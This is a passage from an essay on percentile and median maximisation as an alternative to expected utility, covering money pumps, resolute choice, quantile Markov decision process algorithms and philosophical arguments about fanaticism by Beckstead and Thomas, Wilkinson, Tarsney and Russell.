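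### Whether it makes sense to take the median of utility

In the comments on *Against Expected Utility*, VincentYu also raised the earlier objection that it makes no sense to take the median of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. He argued that a utility function is by definition the function whose expectation a rational agent maximises.

The objection is correct for utilities that come from the theorem. Suppose an agent satisfies the four axioms, and its choices give utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1 to the outcomes 0, 5 and 10. It prefers B, the sure 5, to A, the 60% chance of 10, because B's expected utility is 0.9 and A's is 0.6. But the median utility is 1 for A and 0.9 for B, so the median rule ranks A higher. This ranking contradicts the agent's preference for B, which the utilities are meant to represent.

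But the percentile rule needs only a ranking of outcomes, not these numbers. An agent can form that ranking without considering gambles, by asking which of two lives it would rather have for certain. This also answers the earlier complaint that a defender of the rule has no way to get the ranking. Houshalter replied to VincentYu that "utility" has more than one meaning, and offered to call it a "value function" instead. This reply is stronger than Houshalter's own examples suggest, because the rule leads to the same choice under every value function that ranks lives in the same order.

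A definition also cannot establish that rational agents must maximise an expectation. A median maximiser is never indifferent between a sure 5 and a chance of 10, whatever the probability, so it has no utility function in VincentYu's sense. Calling it irrational for that reason assumes that rational agents must satisfy continuity and independence, which Houshalter disputes.

Defenders of fanaticism also need an independent measure of goodness. Charity Z seems a good bet to them because it might save 10²⁷ lives and each life counts equally. If utility were only a summary of choices, a donor who always refused such bets while obeying the axioms would have bounded utility, and nobody could say that the donor was undervaluing the lives. Such a donor could violate expected value theory, as Wilkinson uses the term, only if the value of the outcomes doesn't depend on the donor's choices between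 gambles.

The percentile rule is therefore much easier to defend if utilities only rank outcomes than if they measure how good the outcomes are. A median maximiser prefers A, a 60% chance of 10 and otherwise 0, to a sure 9.99. If the numbers measure how good the outcomes are, the agent is accepting a 40% chance of losing 9.99 for a 60% chance of gaining 0.01. We can't call this a bad trade if we know only that 10 is better than 9.99 and 9.99 is better than 0.

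Rostek advises against using the rule where the spread of outcomes is a concern, and it surely is one for most people choosing how to live. Even if we can't measure exactly how much better one life is than another, we often know that one difference is far larger than another. For example, an early death is much worse than an ordinary life, while an ordinary life without seat belts is only slightly worse than one with them. A defender of the percentile rule has to explain why an agent that knows this should ignore the sizes of these differences when choosing.

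## Committing to a policy in advance and computing the best one

A percentile maximiser can make a plan and then want to abandon it halfway through, even if nothing unforeseen has happened, because the rule violates independence. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of getting nothing and a 60% chance of later getting to choose between a sure 5 units and a gamble with a 60% chance of 10.

At the start, a median maximiser plans to take the 5, because a plan to gamble has only a 36% chance of succeeding and so a median of 0. If the choice arrives, the gamble's median is 10, so the agent now prefers to gamble. If it acts on that preference, it carries out the policy it ranked lower at the start.

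A commenter on *Median utility rather than mean?* gave an everyday version. A diner prefers ice cream to cake, but switches to cake when the waiter mentions a 50% chance that the kitchen has run out of both.

A trader can profit from such reversals through a series of trades that philosophers call a money pump. Suppose the median maximiser begins with a right to the gamble, which it can use only if the 60% chance succeeds. The trader offers to replace the gamble with the sure 5 for a fee of 4. The agent accepts, because its median rises from 0 to 1. If the 60% chance succeeds, the trader offers to swap the gamble back for another 4. The agent accepts again, because a median of 6 after the fee is better than 5. It now holds the gamble it began with and is 8 units poorer. If the 60% chance fails, it is 4 units poorer.

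An agent that predicts its own behaviour can avoid the pump. It knows it would swap back, so it refuses the first trade. But it also knows it will gamble if it gets the original choice, so its median there is 0 instead of 5. It would give up almost 5 units at the start to have the gamble removed from its options.

### Choosing once and keeping to the choice

Armstrong's solution was to choose a whole policy once and keep to it. In the comments on *Median utility rather than mean?*, he gave two reasons for wanting independence. The philosophical reason is that some possibilities just seem irrelevant to a preference. The other, which he thought much more important, is that independence protects an agent from money pumps.

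Choosing a policy gives the same protection against the trader. Refusing both swaps has a median of 0, swapping twice has a median of −4, and swapping once and keeping the 5 has a median of 1. The agent therefore swaps once and refuses the second swap. More generally, if one policy leaves the agent at least 1 unit worse off than another in every possible life, its percentile is at least 1 unit lower, so the agent won't choose it.

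Armstrong wrote that money pumping is "(almost)" no longer an issue. The "almost" is needed because, if a trader collects fees only in lives that are below the median anyway, the median stays the same and a policy of paying the fees ranks equal to a policy of refusing them.

Houshalter also wanted the agent to commit itself in advance, and pointed out that expected utility doesn't require this because it is "memoryless", meaning that the best way to carry out the rest of a plan is the same at every stage. A percentile maximiser has to remember what it decided and why.

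Mennen was not satisfied, and described an agent that makes only one decision in its life but doesn't know in advance which one. Here is a version with the sure 5 and the gamble:

- In scenario X, which has a probability of 37.5%, the agent simply chooses between them.
- In scenario Y, which has a probability of 62.5%, it also chooses, but has only a 60% chance of receiving what it picks and otherwise gets nothing.

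A median maximiser that judges each scenario separately picks the gamble in X and the 5 in Y, and will pay a fee of 1 for each pick. It then has a 37.5% chance of getting the gamble, a 37.5% chance of getting the 5 and a 25% chance of getting nothing, less the fee in every case. The opposite pick in each scenario would have given it the same chances without the fee.

Houshalter replied that an agent that makes only one decision can't be inconsistent. Mennen answered that it can be inconsistent between different possible worlds. Armstrong had also argued that independence doesn't apply to an agent that chooses only once. But Mennen, following a commenter called V_V, pointed out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory was designed for isolated decisions.

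Whether the example defeats Armstrong's proposal depends on when the agent chooses its policy. If it chooses after learning which scenario it is in, it pays the fee. If it chooses beforehand, it compares a median of 4 for paying in both scenarios with a median of 5 for the free alternative. Elsewhere in the discussion, Mennen asked whether Armstrong meant something like "UDT but with medians", and Armstrong confirmed that he did. In updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses its policy using the probabilities it had before it observed anything.

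This resolves the example, but it requires an agent in scenario X to take the 5 because of a scenario it knows is not the real one, even though it would prefer the gamble if X were all it had to consider. The agent also has to decide how far back in time to start when evaluating policies. Suppose it starts before birth, when it had a 30% chance of growing up in a country where even the best life falls below the median of all its possible lives. If it did grow up there, nothing it does can affect that median, so the rule gives it no reason to prefer one choice to another. An expected-value maximiser doesn't have this problem, because a choice that improves its prospects in one country also improves its average over all of them.

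Mennen thought that choosing a policy based on the prior would make it hard to establish either the rule's faults or its supposed advantages. If the policy were too close to the one with the highest average utility, it might still pay the mugger.

### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen discussed this sort of conflict in 1990. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, draw on his work to distinguish three responses for an agent whose preferences change as its plan unfolds:

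- A consequentialist agent does whatever is best from its current position, even if the whole sequence is not the best available.
- A resolute agent picks the best policy at the start and does not deviate from it.
- A "sophisticated resolute" agent picks a policy at the start that compromises between how good it looks then and how good it will look later.

Gilbert and colleagues take the resolute approach because a consequentialist agent with such preferences may end up with a dominated result, as the money pump shows. That is a good reason to want to be resolute, but less clearly a reason to take the 5 once the choice arrives. By then no trader is waiting, the 40% chance of nothing has passed, and an agent applying its rule to what can still happen would prefer the gamble. To take the 5, a resolute agent has to treat having made a plan as a reason in itself.

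A contract or a machine that carries out the plan automatically would avoid this difficulty by removing the later choice. But for most choices in life, no such device is available.

The compromise policy doesn't help much in the example. Taking the 5 is better by 5 units when judged at the start, and gambling is better by 5 units when judged later, so the choice depends entirely on how much weight each moment gets.

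### Taking a percentile afresh at each step

Economists have developed a version of the rule that needs no commitment. In *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, de Castro and Galvao (2018) replace the average in the usual equation for planning over time with a percentile. The value of the agent's position today is

v = max {u + β·Qτ(v′)},

where u is today's utility, v′ is the value of tomorrow's position, Qτ is its τ-percentile and β is a discount factor that makes later utility count for less. The agent works backwards from the end, and applies the same percentile at each step to the values it has already found.

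These preferences are dynamically consistent. If one plan is at least as good as another today and will be at least as good tomorrow whatever happens, the agent ranks it at least as high now, because raising tomorrow's value in every possible case can't lower its percentile. So the agent has no reason to abandon a plan it made by this method.

The economists also wanted a model that separates how much people dislike risk from how willing they are to shift spending from one year to another. In the standard model of saving, the curvature of the utility function determines both, though they seem to be different things. In *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences*, de Castro, Galvao and Nunes (2025) explain that in this model τ alone determines the attitude to risk, and the utility function governs only the timing of spending. They extend the model so that chance can affect a person's future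 wealth directly, and apply it to saving and job search.

One drawback is that the rule no longer depends only on the order of outcomes. It adds today's utility to a percentile of tomorrow's value, so the distances between utilities also matter. De Castro and Galvao acknowledge that this may seem to conflict with the ordinal nature of percentiles, and they derive the addition from a separate condition on preferences over time.

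A bigger problem is that the step-by-step value may not be close to any percentile of what the agent will get. In the opening example, with no discounting, valuing the gamble at its median of 10 makes the whole situation worth 10 at the start. The agent would then give up 9 units to be in it, even though 64% of the time it would get nothing back.

More steps make this worse. If a prize requires 27 successes in a row, each with a 60% chance, the probability of winning it is about one in a million. If the agent learns the results one at a time, the step-by-step median treats the prize as certain. An agent that wanted to avoid giving up a great deal for tiny chances would then give up almost the full value of the prize for a one-in-a-million chance of winning it, which even an expected-value maximiser would never do.

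Repeated dangers can lead to the opposite error. Suppose an agent faces a 1% risk of losing a million units each year for 100 years, and can remove any year's risk for 1 unit. Without precautions, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the median life includes one. An agent that maximises the median of its lifetime utility takes the precaution in 32 of the years, which brings that chance just below 50%. An agent that maximises the median separately each year never takes it, because a 1% risk doesn't affect that year's median.

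Using the 5th percentile instead doesn't help. It requires the precaution in 95 of the 100 years when applied to the whole century but, like the median, in none of them when applied year by year, because the disaster's annual chance of 1% is below 5%.

If the yearly chance of a loss is slightly above the cutoff, the step-by-step rule exaggerates the risk. Suppose each year brings a 94% chance of gaining 1 unit and a 6% chance of losing 1. The 5th percentile for each year is a loss of 1, so the step-by-step value of 100 such years is −100, but the 5th percentile of the total over those years is a gain of 80.

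The result also depends on the length of a step. An agent that uses the 5th percentile ignores the 1% yearly risk if it plans in steps of five years or less, because the risk over five years is 4.9%. With six-year steps the risk is 5.9%, and the agent treats the disaster as if it were certain in every step. The model may still describe how people save from year to year. But when it is used to judge a whole life, it doesn't combine the risks from different steps, and Armstrong relied on combining risks.

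### Finding the best policy by searching over targets

If the agent keeps judging by a percentile of lifetime utility, it must find the policy that makes that percentile as high as possible. The usual setting for this problem is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states in a series of steps. At each step it chooses an action, which determines how much utility it receives and the probability of each next state.

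An agent maximizing expected value can work backwards from the last step to find the best action in each state. It can ignore the utility it has already received, since that adds the same amount to every option. When the agent maximizes a percentile instead, the utility already received can change which action is best. Gilbert and colleagues handle this by turning the problem into a series of easier ones.

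To test whether any policy's τ-percentile can reach a target x, the agent can look for the policy with the smallest chance of ending below x. If there are finitely many possible totals, a policy's τ-percentile is at least x exactly when this chance is less than τ. So if the smallest chance is less than τ, the target is achievable and the agent tries a higher one. Otherwise it tries a lower one.

To find the smallest chance, the agent treats its running total c as part of the state. Let L(t, s, c) be the lowest achievable chance of ending below x from state s at step t with a running total of c. At the end, L is 1 if c is below x and 0 otherwise. At each earlier step,

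L(t, s, c) = min over actions of the average of L(t + 1, s′, c + r),

where r is the utility received, s′ is the next state, and the average uses the probabilities that the action gives to each next state.

Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017), in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*, describe a game that is small enough to solve by hand. A gambler first wins or loses $50 with equal probability. The gambler then chooses between two fair bets, one to win or lose $20 and one to win or lose $100. Take $1 as 1 unit of utility and start with a target of 30:

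| Running total | Chance of ending below 30 with the $20 bet | Chance of ending below 30 with the $100 bet |
|---|---|---|
| +50 | 0% | 50% |
| −50 | 100% | 50% |

The best policy for this target is to bet $20 after a win and $100 after a loss. Since a win and a loss are equally likely, the overall chance of ending below 30 is 25%. Repeating the calculation for other targets gives the following results, where each row shows the highest target with that chance:

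| Target | Bet after winning $50 | Bet after losing $50 | Lowest chance of ending below the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| −70 | either | $20 | 0% |
| 30 | $20 | $100 | 25% |
| 50 | either | $100 | 50% |
| 150 | $100 | either | 75% |

A median maximiser needs a chance below 50%, so its best result is 30. The best result is −70 at the 5th percentile, 50 at the 60th, and 150 at the 90th. An agent that applies the median separately at each step always bets $20, because that bet alone has a median of −20 and the other has a median of −100. Its lifetime median is −30, which is 60 below the best achievable median of 30.

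Every policy in this game has an average outcome of zero, so an expected-value maximiser is indifferent between them. The median maximiser plays safe when ahead and chases its losses when behind, which gives it a 25% chance of losing $150. Li and colleagues present this as reasonable because a gambler who has lost $50 and bets only $20 is sure to end with a loss. But many people would think a loss of $30 or $70 was much better than one of $150.

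The search takes few rounds even when there are many possible totals, because each round halves the range of targets. If lifetime utility lies between 0 and a million, 20 rounds find the best percentile to within 1 unit. Most of the computation is within the rounds, since each one requires a result for every combination of state and running total.

Once a committed agent has used this method to find its target, it can ignore percentiles and maximise its chance of reaching that target. This is in effect the target rule that Manski studied. It is a case of maximising expected utility, so the agent never wants to change its plan. Armstrong had made the similar point that almost any median-maximising policy maximises the expected value of some utility function. But the target rule's utility function is odd, because in the game it treats a final loss of $150 as no worse than a gain of $29.

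### Carrying the percentile level forward

Li and colleagues solve the problem by tracking a percentile level, τ, instead of fixing a target. This level changes with the agent's luck. An agent that maximises the τ-percentile can let a share τ of its possible lives fall below that percentile, and it has to divide this share among the states that might come next.

If the next state will be sᵢ with probability pᵢ, the agent assigns it a level qᵢ, subject to

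p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … ≤ τ.

The value of state sᵢ is the best qᵢ-percentile the agent can get from there, plus the utility it receives on the way. The agent's score is the lowest of these values, excluding any state with a level of 1, because the agent has written off all the lives that pass through it. The best division of the budget maximizes this score.

In the game, the best result of the second bet is −20 at any level up to 0.5 and 100 at any higher level. After a win, the final total is therefore 30 at low levels and 150 at high ones. After a loss, it is −70 or 50. The solution starts with an empty budget and always spends on whichever state is holding the score down:

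1. With nothing to spend, the score is −70, from the lives that begin with a loss.
2. Giving up the worse half of those lives uses 25% of the budget. The lives that begin with a loss now count as 50, and the score is 30, from the lives that begin with a win.
3. Giving up the worse half of the lives that begin with a win uses another 25%, and the score is 50.
4. Writing off the remaining lives that begin with a loss brings the total to 75%, and the score is 150.

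These are the same four scores as in the table of targets, but a single pass produced the answers for every percentile. The agent also uses the levels to decide how to act. An agent that maximises the median can start at a level of 0.5, then move to a slightly lower level after a win and bet $20, or to a slightly higher level after a loss and bet $100. Li and colleagues describe the level as a summary of the agent's history that makes the agent more cautious after good luck and more aggressive after bad luck.

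This also explains the change of mind in the opening example. The lives in which the choice never arrives use up most of the median maximiser's budget, so an agent that keeps to its plan should judge the choice by about the 17th percentile. To maximise its lifetime median, an agent must therefore give up using the median at every step and make most of its later choices at some other percentile, which depends on things that might have happened but didn't.

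Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, corrected some technical inaccuracies in this method and proved that the corrected version works for percentiles. They also found that a similar method for expected shortfall, the average of the worst outcomes, can fail to find the best policy however finely it divides the levels. Several published algorithms had relied on that method. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the failure to a gap between a policy's true expected shortfall and the value the method calculates for it.

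Methods that use the running total don't have this flaw. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding the running total to the state lets an agent optimise many features of its outcome distribution, including expected shortfall, without remembering the rest of its history.

### When the probabilities are unknown

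Dividing up the budget requires knowing the probability of each next state. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, avoid this requirement by drawing a level at random between 0 and 1, rather than choosing one for each next state, and reading off the best result at that level. In the game, a random level gives 30 or 150 with equal probability after a win, and −70 or 50 after a loss. The four results are equally likely, so their median is again 30. An agent can make these draws while it learns from experience, and Hau and colleagues proved that a learning method based on them converges to the best policy for a chosen percentile. They describe it as the first method to do so without a model of the probabilities.

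Learning is harder for a percentile than for an average because a small change in a probability can make a percentile jump. A median maximiser may need to know whether the chance of a prize is 49% or 51%, and estimating such a probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 trials. Errors in the utilities do much less harm, because if every total is wrong by at most 1 unit, every percentile is also wrong by at most 1 unit.

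In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026) reduce the jumps by averaging the percentiles in a narrow band just below τ while the agent is learning. They prove that the agent's average shortfall from the best percentile then shrinks towards zero as it repeats the task. But they also prove that the closer some policy's chance of a worse result is to τ, the more any learner can be made to lose before it finds out which side of τ that chance is on.

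These guarantees apply to an agent that can attempt the same task thousands of times. Someone choosing a policy for their whole life gets one attempt. They can learn the probabilities of events that recur within a life, but have to calculate the distribution of lifetime utility from those probabilities.

That calculation can be very hard. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues prove that finding the exact percentile of a single fixed policy is PP-hard, even with two states and no choices to make. A fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem in PP, a class that includes all of NP. The number of possible totals can double at each step, so 40 steps can produce about a trillion of them. If the utilities are whole numbers of moderate size, many of these totals coincide, and Li and colleagues' method runs in a reasonable time. Rounding the utilities therefore makes the problem manageable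 but introduces a small error in the percentile.

For larger problems, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Buffered Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-vaezi and Khodadadian, 2026) trains neural networks that take the running total as an input. In one test, the seller of an asset starts with an offer of 5 and can make up to ten decisions. Each time the seller waits, a new offer arrives, equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 24. A seller who never accepts gets nothing. Across 2,000 practice runs, the networks came closer to the best achievable percentile than two standard learning methods did, but not as close as the method that estimates the probabilities explicitly. The researchers repeated the experiment only three times, so the exact differences aren't reliable.

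This problem is simple enough to solve with targets. After turning down the first offer, the seller will see nine more. The chance that all nine are below x is (x/25)⁹. This chance is 47% for a target of 23 and 69% for 24, so the highest achievable median is 23. The highest achievable 10th percentile is 19, and the highest 90th percentile is 24. A seller who maximises the chance of getting at least 23 will turn down an offer of 22 with one offer left, for an 8% chance of 23 or 24. An expected-value maximiser would accept anything above 12 at that point.

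## Whether refusing fanaticism costs too much

Someone who finds these results hard to accept could look for a better way to refuse long shots. But several philosophers have argued that any theory that avoids fanaticism has some other implication that is about as hard to believe. If they are right, a few strange results don't by themselves rule out the percentile rule, because it has to be compared with the alternatives.

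### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas start with a dying person who has a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal because it offers ten times as many years with only a slightly lower chance of getting them. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

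Every theory has to respond to cases like this in one of three ways:

- A reckless theory (their word for a fanatical one) prefers a tiny enough chance of a vast enough payoff to the sure year.
- A timid theory refuses some swap, however much the payoff would grow. However strictly we define a "slight" drop in probability, there is some payoff and some slight drop in its probability that no larger payoff can make up for.
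- A non-transitive theory approves of every swap but denies that the last ticket is better than the first.

If a theory is not timid, a large enough payoff always makes up for a slight drop in probability. A finite series of tickets, each slightly less likely to win than the one before but better because its payoff is much larger, can take the probability from 1 to any level above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

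The rule Samuelson rejected, choosing whichever option is more likely to leave you better off, is non-transitive here. Suppose each ticket works only if the one before it would have worked. The rule then ranks each ticket above the one before it, because swapping is far more likely to add years than to lose them. But it also ranks the original ticket above any later ticket that will probably fail.

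The percentile rule is transitive and it isn't reckless, so it must be timid. Here is how it scores the tickets when nothing else is uncertain:

| Swaps accepted | Years if the ticket works | Chance that it works | Median | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 51 | 10⁵¹ | 95.03% | 10⁵¹ | 10⁵¹ |
| 52 | 10⁵² | 94.93% | 10⁵² | 0 |
| 692 | 10⁶⁹² | 50.04% | 10⁶⁹² | 0 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 49.99% | 0 | 0 |

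A median maximiser accepts 692 swaps and refuses the 693rd, while an agent that maximises the 5th percentile stops after 51. The 693rd swap lowers the chance of success by only about 0.05 percentage points, but the median maximiser would refuse it however many extra years it offered. Before that point, the median maximiser ignores the growing risk of failure. If each swap added one second instead of multiplying the years by ten, it would still accept 692 of them, trading a certain year for a 50.04% chance of a year and eleven and a half minutes.

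Other uncertainty hardly reduces the drop in the median. Suppose the dying person also cares about their family's welfare, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation worth one year of life. The 693rd swap still cuts the median from about 10⁶⁹² years to about 3.5.

Wilkinson's first argument in *In defence of fanaticism*, which he credits to Beckstead, uses a similar series. It starts with saving one life for certain, then saving 10 billion lives with probability 0.999999, and each later option offers far more lives at a slightly lower probability. This continuum argument assumes only transitivity and the principle that a large enough prize can always make up for some small proportional cut in probability. Wilkinson grants that a reader might rather give up this principle than accept fanaticism.

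That seems a fair response to the argument, since some theories can reject the principle fairly plausibly. An agent with bounded utility stops swapping because it already has nearly everything it could want. The percentile rule can't be defended this way. It has what Beckstead and Thomas call "threshold timidity", meaning that no payoff with a probability below the threshold (here 1 − τ) is better than any positive payoff with a probability above it. For example, a median maximiser prefers a 50.01% chance of one extra second to a 49.99% chance of 10⁸⁰ happy years.

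One of their cases, adapted here to the median, shows that a small drawback can lead the agent to reject a large improvement. A rescue system has a 50.01% chance of saving 1,000 people. A new design would work in the same circumstances, saving 10,000 people with probability 49.99% and 999 with probability 0.02%. The new design looks much better, since at worst it saves one person fewer. But it lowers the median number saved from 1,000 to 999, so a median maximiser keeps the old system.

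The threshold also creates a problem in Wilkinson's next argument, which is about scale. If one gamble is better than another, it should presumably stay better when we multiply every outcome's value by the same number. Bounded utility violates this principle, because an agent may take a gamble when a few lives are at stake but refuse it when billions are. The percentile rule satisfies the principle because it uses only the order of outcomes.

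But Wilkinson proves that a non-fanatical theory that respects scale and stochastic dominance must be extremely sensitive to tiny differences in probability, as the percentile rule is at its threshold. He adds that people can rarely know probabilities that precisely, so such a theory will often leave them unsure what to do.

Fanatics are also sensitive to tiny differences, since changing a probability from zero to one in a googol can reverse their choices. Wilkinson replies that going from impossible to possible is a difference in kind, while going from 49.99% to 50.01% is only a difference in degree. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but it is little help to anyone who can't tell whether a far-fetched possibility has a probability of exactly zero.

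### Small shifts in middling probabilities

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that few real choices are between a sure good and a tiny chance of a prize. A voter's candidate, for example, already has a middling chance of winning, and one more vote raises it very slightly. Someone who objects to giving up a lot for a tiny chance should presumably also object to giving up a lot for such a tiny increase.

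The percentile rule sometimes requires an agent to give up a great deal for a tiny increase in probability. Suppose an agent has a 49.9999% chance of receiving a million units and otherwise gets nothing. Raising that chance to 50.0001% is worth 2 units to an expected-value maximiser. It raises the median from zero to a million, so a median maximiser would give up almost a million units for it. Here the rule meant to prevent fanaticism allows a sacrifice about half a million times as large as expected-value maximisation would. If the same increase took the chance from 20% to 20.0002%, and nothing else were uncertain, the median maximiser would give up nothing for it.

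Tarsney proves that no theory can avoid this kind of choice everywhere without serious problems. A theory is generally anti-fanatical if there is some sure improvement that it always prefers to a small enough shift in probability, no matter how far apart the outcomes are or how likely each was initially. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely states of the world, with 1,001 units in each. A tempter offers to add 1 unit in every state and remove 1,001 units from state 1, then makes the same offer for state 2, and so on. Each offer combines a sure gain of 1 unit with a one in a thousand chance of losing 1,001.

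If the theory ranks the sure improvement higher at these numbers, an agent who follows it accepts every offer. After 1,000 offers, the agent has gained 1,000 units and lost 1,001 in every state, and so has 1,000 units for certain instead of 1,001. The agent must then either prefer the smaller sure amount or have circular preferences. The only other assumption in the proof is that any outcome could be at least slightly better.

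A median maximiser accepts the first 499 offers, which raise its median from 1,001 to 1,500, but escapes the circle by refusing the 500th, which would cut its median to 500. Its caution about the 500th state is as excessive as its indifference to the other 499. An expected value maximiser rejects every offer because each one loses a thousandth of a unit on average.

Theories with bounded utility also choose fanatically in some cases of this kind. If the world will probably be close to the best it can be, a small sure improvement adds almost nothing to expected utility, so a tiny reduction in the risk of disaster can be worth more. These theories therefore fail Tarsney's test too, but where the percentile rule fails depends on an arbitrary choice of τ.

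### Distant galaxies and ancient history

Philosophers object to judging outcomes by average welfare because whether it is good to have a child could then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to a similar problem, as do Beckstead and Thomas.

If the agent knows what happened in the past, the percentile rule avoids the problem. A known amount of past happiness adds the same number to every possible total, so it raises every percentile equally and can't change the ranking of options. With bounded utility, however, a good enough past can bring total utility close to its upper bound, making present benefits seem trivial.

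Trouble begins when the agent is uncertain. Beckstead and Thomas describe a choice about creating happy lives here when a distant galaxy may contain some already. The choice can't affect the distant lives, but the same unknown facts determine what happens in both places. In this version, the numbers suit the median:

| | State 1 (49.99%) | State 2 (0.02%) | State 3 (49.99%) | Median total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
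| Distant lives, whatever the agent does | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Option B creates here | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Option C creates here | 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A median maximiser that counts all these lives chooses B. It prefers a 0.02% chance of creating one life to a 49.99% chance of creating a trillion, because one life might exist in a galaxy that the maximiser can't affect. Without the distant life, both options would have a median of zero, and any sensible tie-breaker would favour C.

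Wilkinson's version works even if the gamble has no connection to the distant facts. Suppose a donor can save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving a million. If nothing else is uncertain, a donor who maximises the median saves the one life. But suppose the donor also counts the value of everything that happened in the Bronze Age Indus Valley civilisation, about which we know little. If the donor's uncertainty about that value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of more than about 79 lives, the 1% chance raises the median total value by more than one life, so the donor takes the gamble.

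Wilkinson then imagines that the donor could spend years on research and settle what happened there. Whatever the answer, the uncertainty would be gone and the donor would go back to saving the one life. The donor therefore already knows that they would choose the sure rescue if they knew more, but they still choose the gamble. If the standard deviation is 1,000, the gamble raises the median by 12.7 lives, while the sure rescue raises it by only 1. A donor who expected to recalculate after the research would let 11 other people die to prevent the research.

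Committing to a policy in advance, as Armstrong recommended, removes the reason to stop the research, but it makes the donor's choice depend on what actually happened in the Indus Valley. Wilkinson considers this an even more severe form of the objection. Before the results arrive, the donor's best plan is to gamble if the ancient events turn out to be worth less than about 12.7 lives above the middle estimate, and to save the one life if they are worth between 12.7 and 13.7 above it. If they are worth more, the donor's choice doesn't affect the median. This plan raises the median by 13.7 instead of 12.7.

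Some cases of this kind affect every theory that respects stochastic dominance. In the donor's choice, the gamble stochastically dominates the sure rescue if the background has a Cauchy distribution with a width of at least 100 lives, so no percentile is lower with the gamble. Tarsney proved more generally that, with enough background uncertainty of a suitable kind, an option with a higher expected value stochastically dominates its rival.

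Whether our real uncertainty is often wide enough is partly an empirical question. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that it often is for chances of at least one in a billion, because the value of the universe depends on how many inhabited planets there are, and we are extremely unsure of that number. Even some credence in a heavy-tailed distribution makes the overall distribution heavy-tailed.

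The median can also favour a long shot that isn't dominant. If background uncertainty is normally distributed, the median favours a chance p of an enormous prize over one life for certain once the standard deviation exceeds about 0.8/p lives. For a one-in-a-billion chance, that is about 800 million lives. Someone who counts every life in the universe may well be that uncertain, so the rule gives them little protection from long shots.

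It helps an agent that counts only its own life, such as Bostrom's Pascal, much more. His total doesn't include distant galaxies. It might include uncertain facts about his own past, such as whether he was happy as a small child, but these add far less uncertainty than the fate of other planets would.

Bradley Monton argued that, because we live only once, we should care about how our lives actually go and needn't maximise expected value. Wilkinson finds this quite reasonable for choices about one's own life, but less persuasive for moral choices, because countless people make them and independent long shots will eventually succeed for some of those people.

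### The price of being fanatical

Fanatics have serious problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness alone is enough to construct something like the St Petersburg game. The first payoff can be anything. The second is large enough that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain, the third is large enough that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers all these chances is better than any of its possible results. A fanatic who sees the result of one such gamble will therefore want to swap it for an independent copy of the gamble, whatever the result is.

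A percentile maximiser doesn't have this problem, because a percentile of such a gamble is always one of its possible results. The median of the St Petersburg game is 2, so someone who has won 4 or more would rather keep it than play again.

Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinite payoffs. If a one in a trillion chance of some huge finite payoff is better than a sure good, then the same chance of an infinite payoff must also be better than the sure good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future society that is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. Fanatics in that society would probably spend nearly everything on research into how to achieve it, and might never build the utopia they could have had. A median maximiser would build the utopia unless the research was more likely than not to succeed, or its lifetime utility was already so uncertain that even a small chance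 of success would raise the median a lot.

Russell uses these gambles to argue against the arguments from distant galaxies and ancient history. The natural principle behind the first argument is separability, the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. Let W be the number of happy lives that a St Petersburg game produces. Gamble X gives 1 life if an extra coin lands heads and 2W − 1 lives if it lands tails, while gamble Y does the reverse.

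X gives 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8, and so on, so W stochastically dominates it. W dominates Y for the same reason. Separability then implies that having W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than having X here and Y there. But X and Y always add up to 2W, so the two combinations produce the same number of lives in every case. Separability therefore can't be true in general if stochastic dominance is true and only the number of lives matters.

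Russell finds the same weakness in the Indus Valley argument, which relies on the principle that if nothing you could learn would make one option better than another, it isn't better now. Suppose a fanatic can choose between two independent St Petersburg games, and the first pays an extra unit. The first is better by dominance, but once the fanatic learned what it had paid, they would always prefer the second. So fanaticism violates the principle that Wilkinson uses to defend it.

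We could restrict separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the principle about learning to finitely many possible discoveries. Fanaticism is consistent with both restricted principles. Russell doubts that the restrictions are well motivated, since the original reasons for the principles have nothing to do with finiteness. Still, it matters that an expected-value maximiser needs a gamble with infinitely many outcomes to get into this kind of trouble, while a median maximiser gets into it with a 60% chance of 10 units and a 40% chance that its choice won't matter.

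Another of Russell's results helps compare the percentile rule with its rivals. Suppose a theory respects dominance, ignores known facts about distant places, can compare simple gambles, and sets no limit on how far gains or losses in one place can make up for those in another. If it also satisfies a finite version of the independence axiom, it must be fanatical about gains or about losses.

The utility function −2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of happy lives, illustrates why. Adding known distant lives multiplies every utility by the same positive number, so it never changes how options rank. Utility also stays below zero however many happy lives there are. But if negative n represents unhappy lives, utility falls to −2, −4, −8 and so on without limit, so the agent becomes fanatical about losses.

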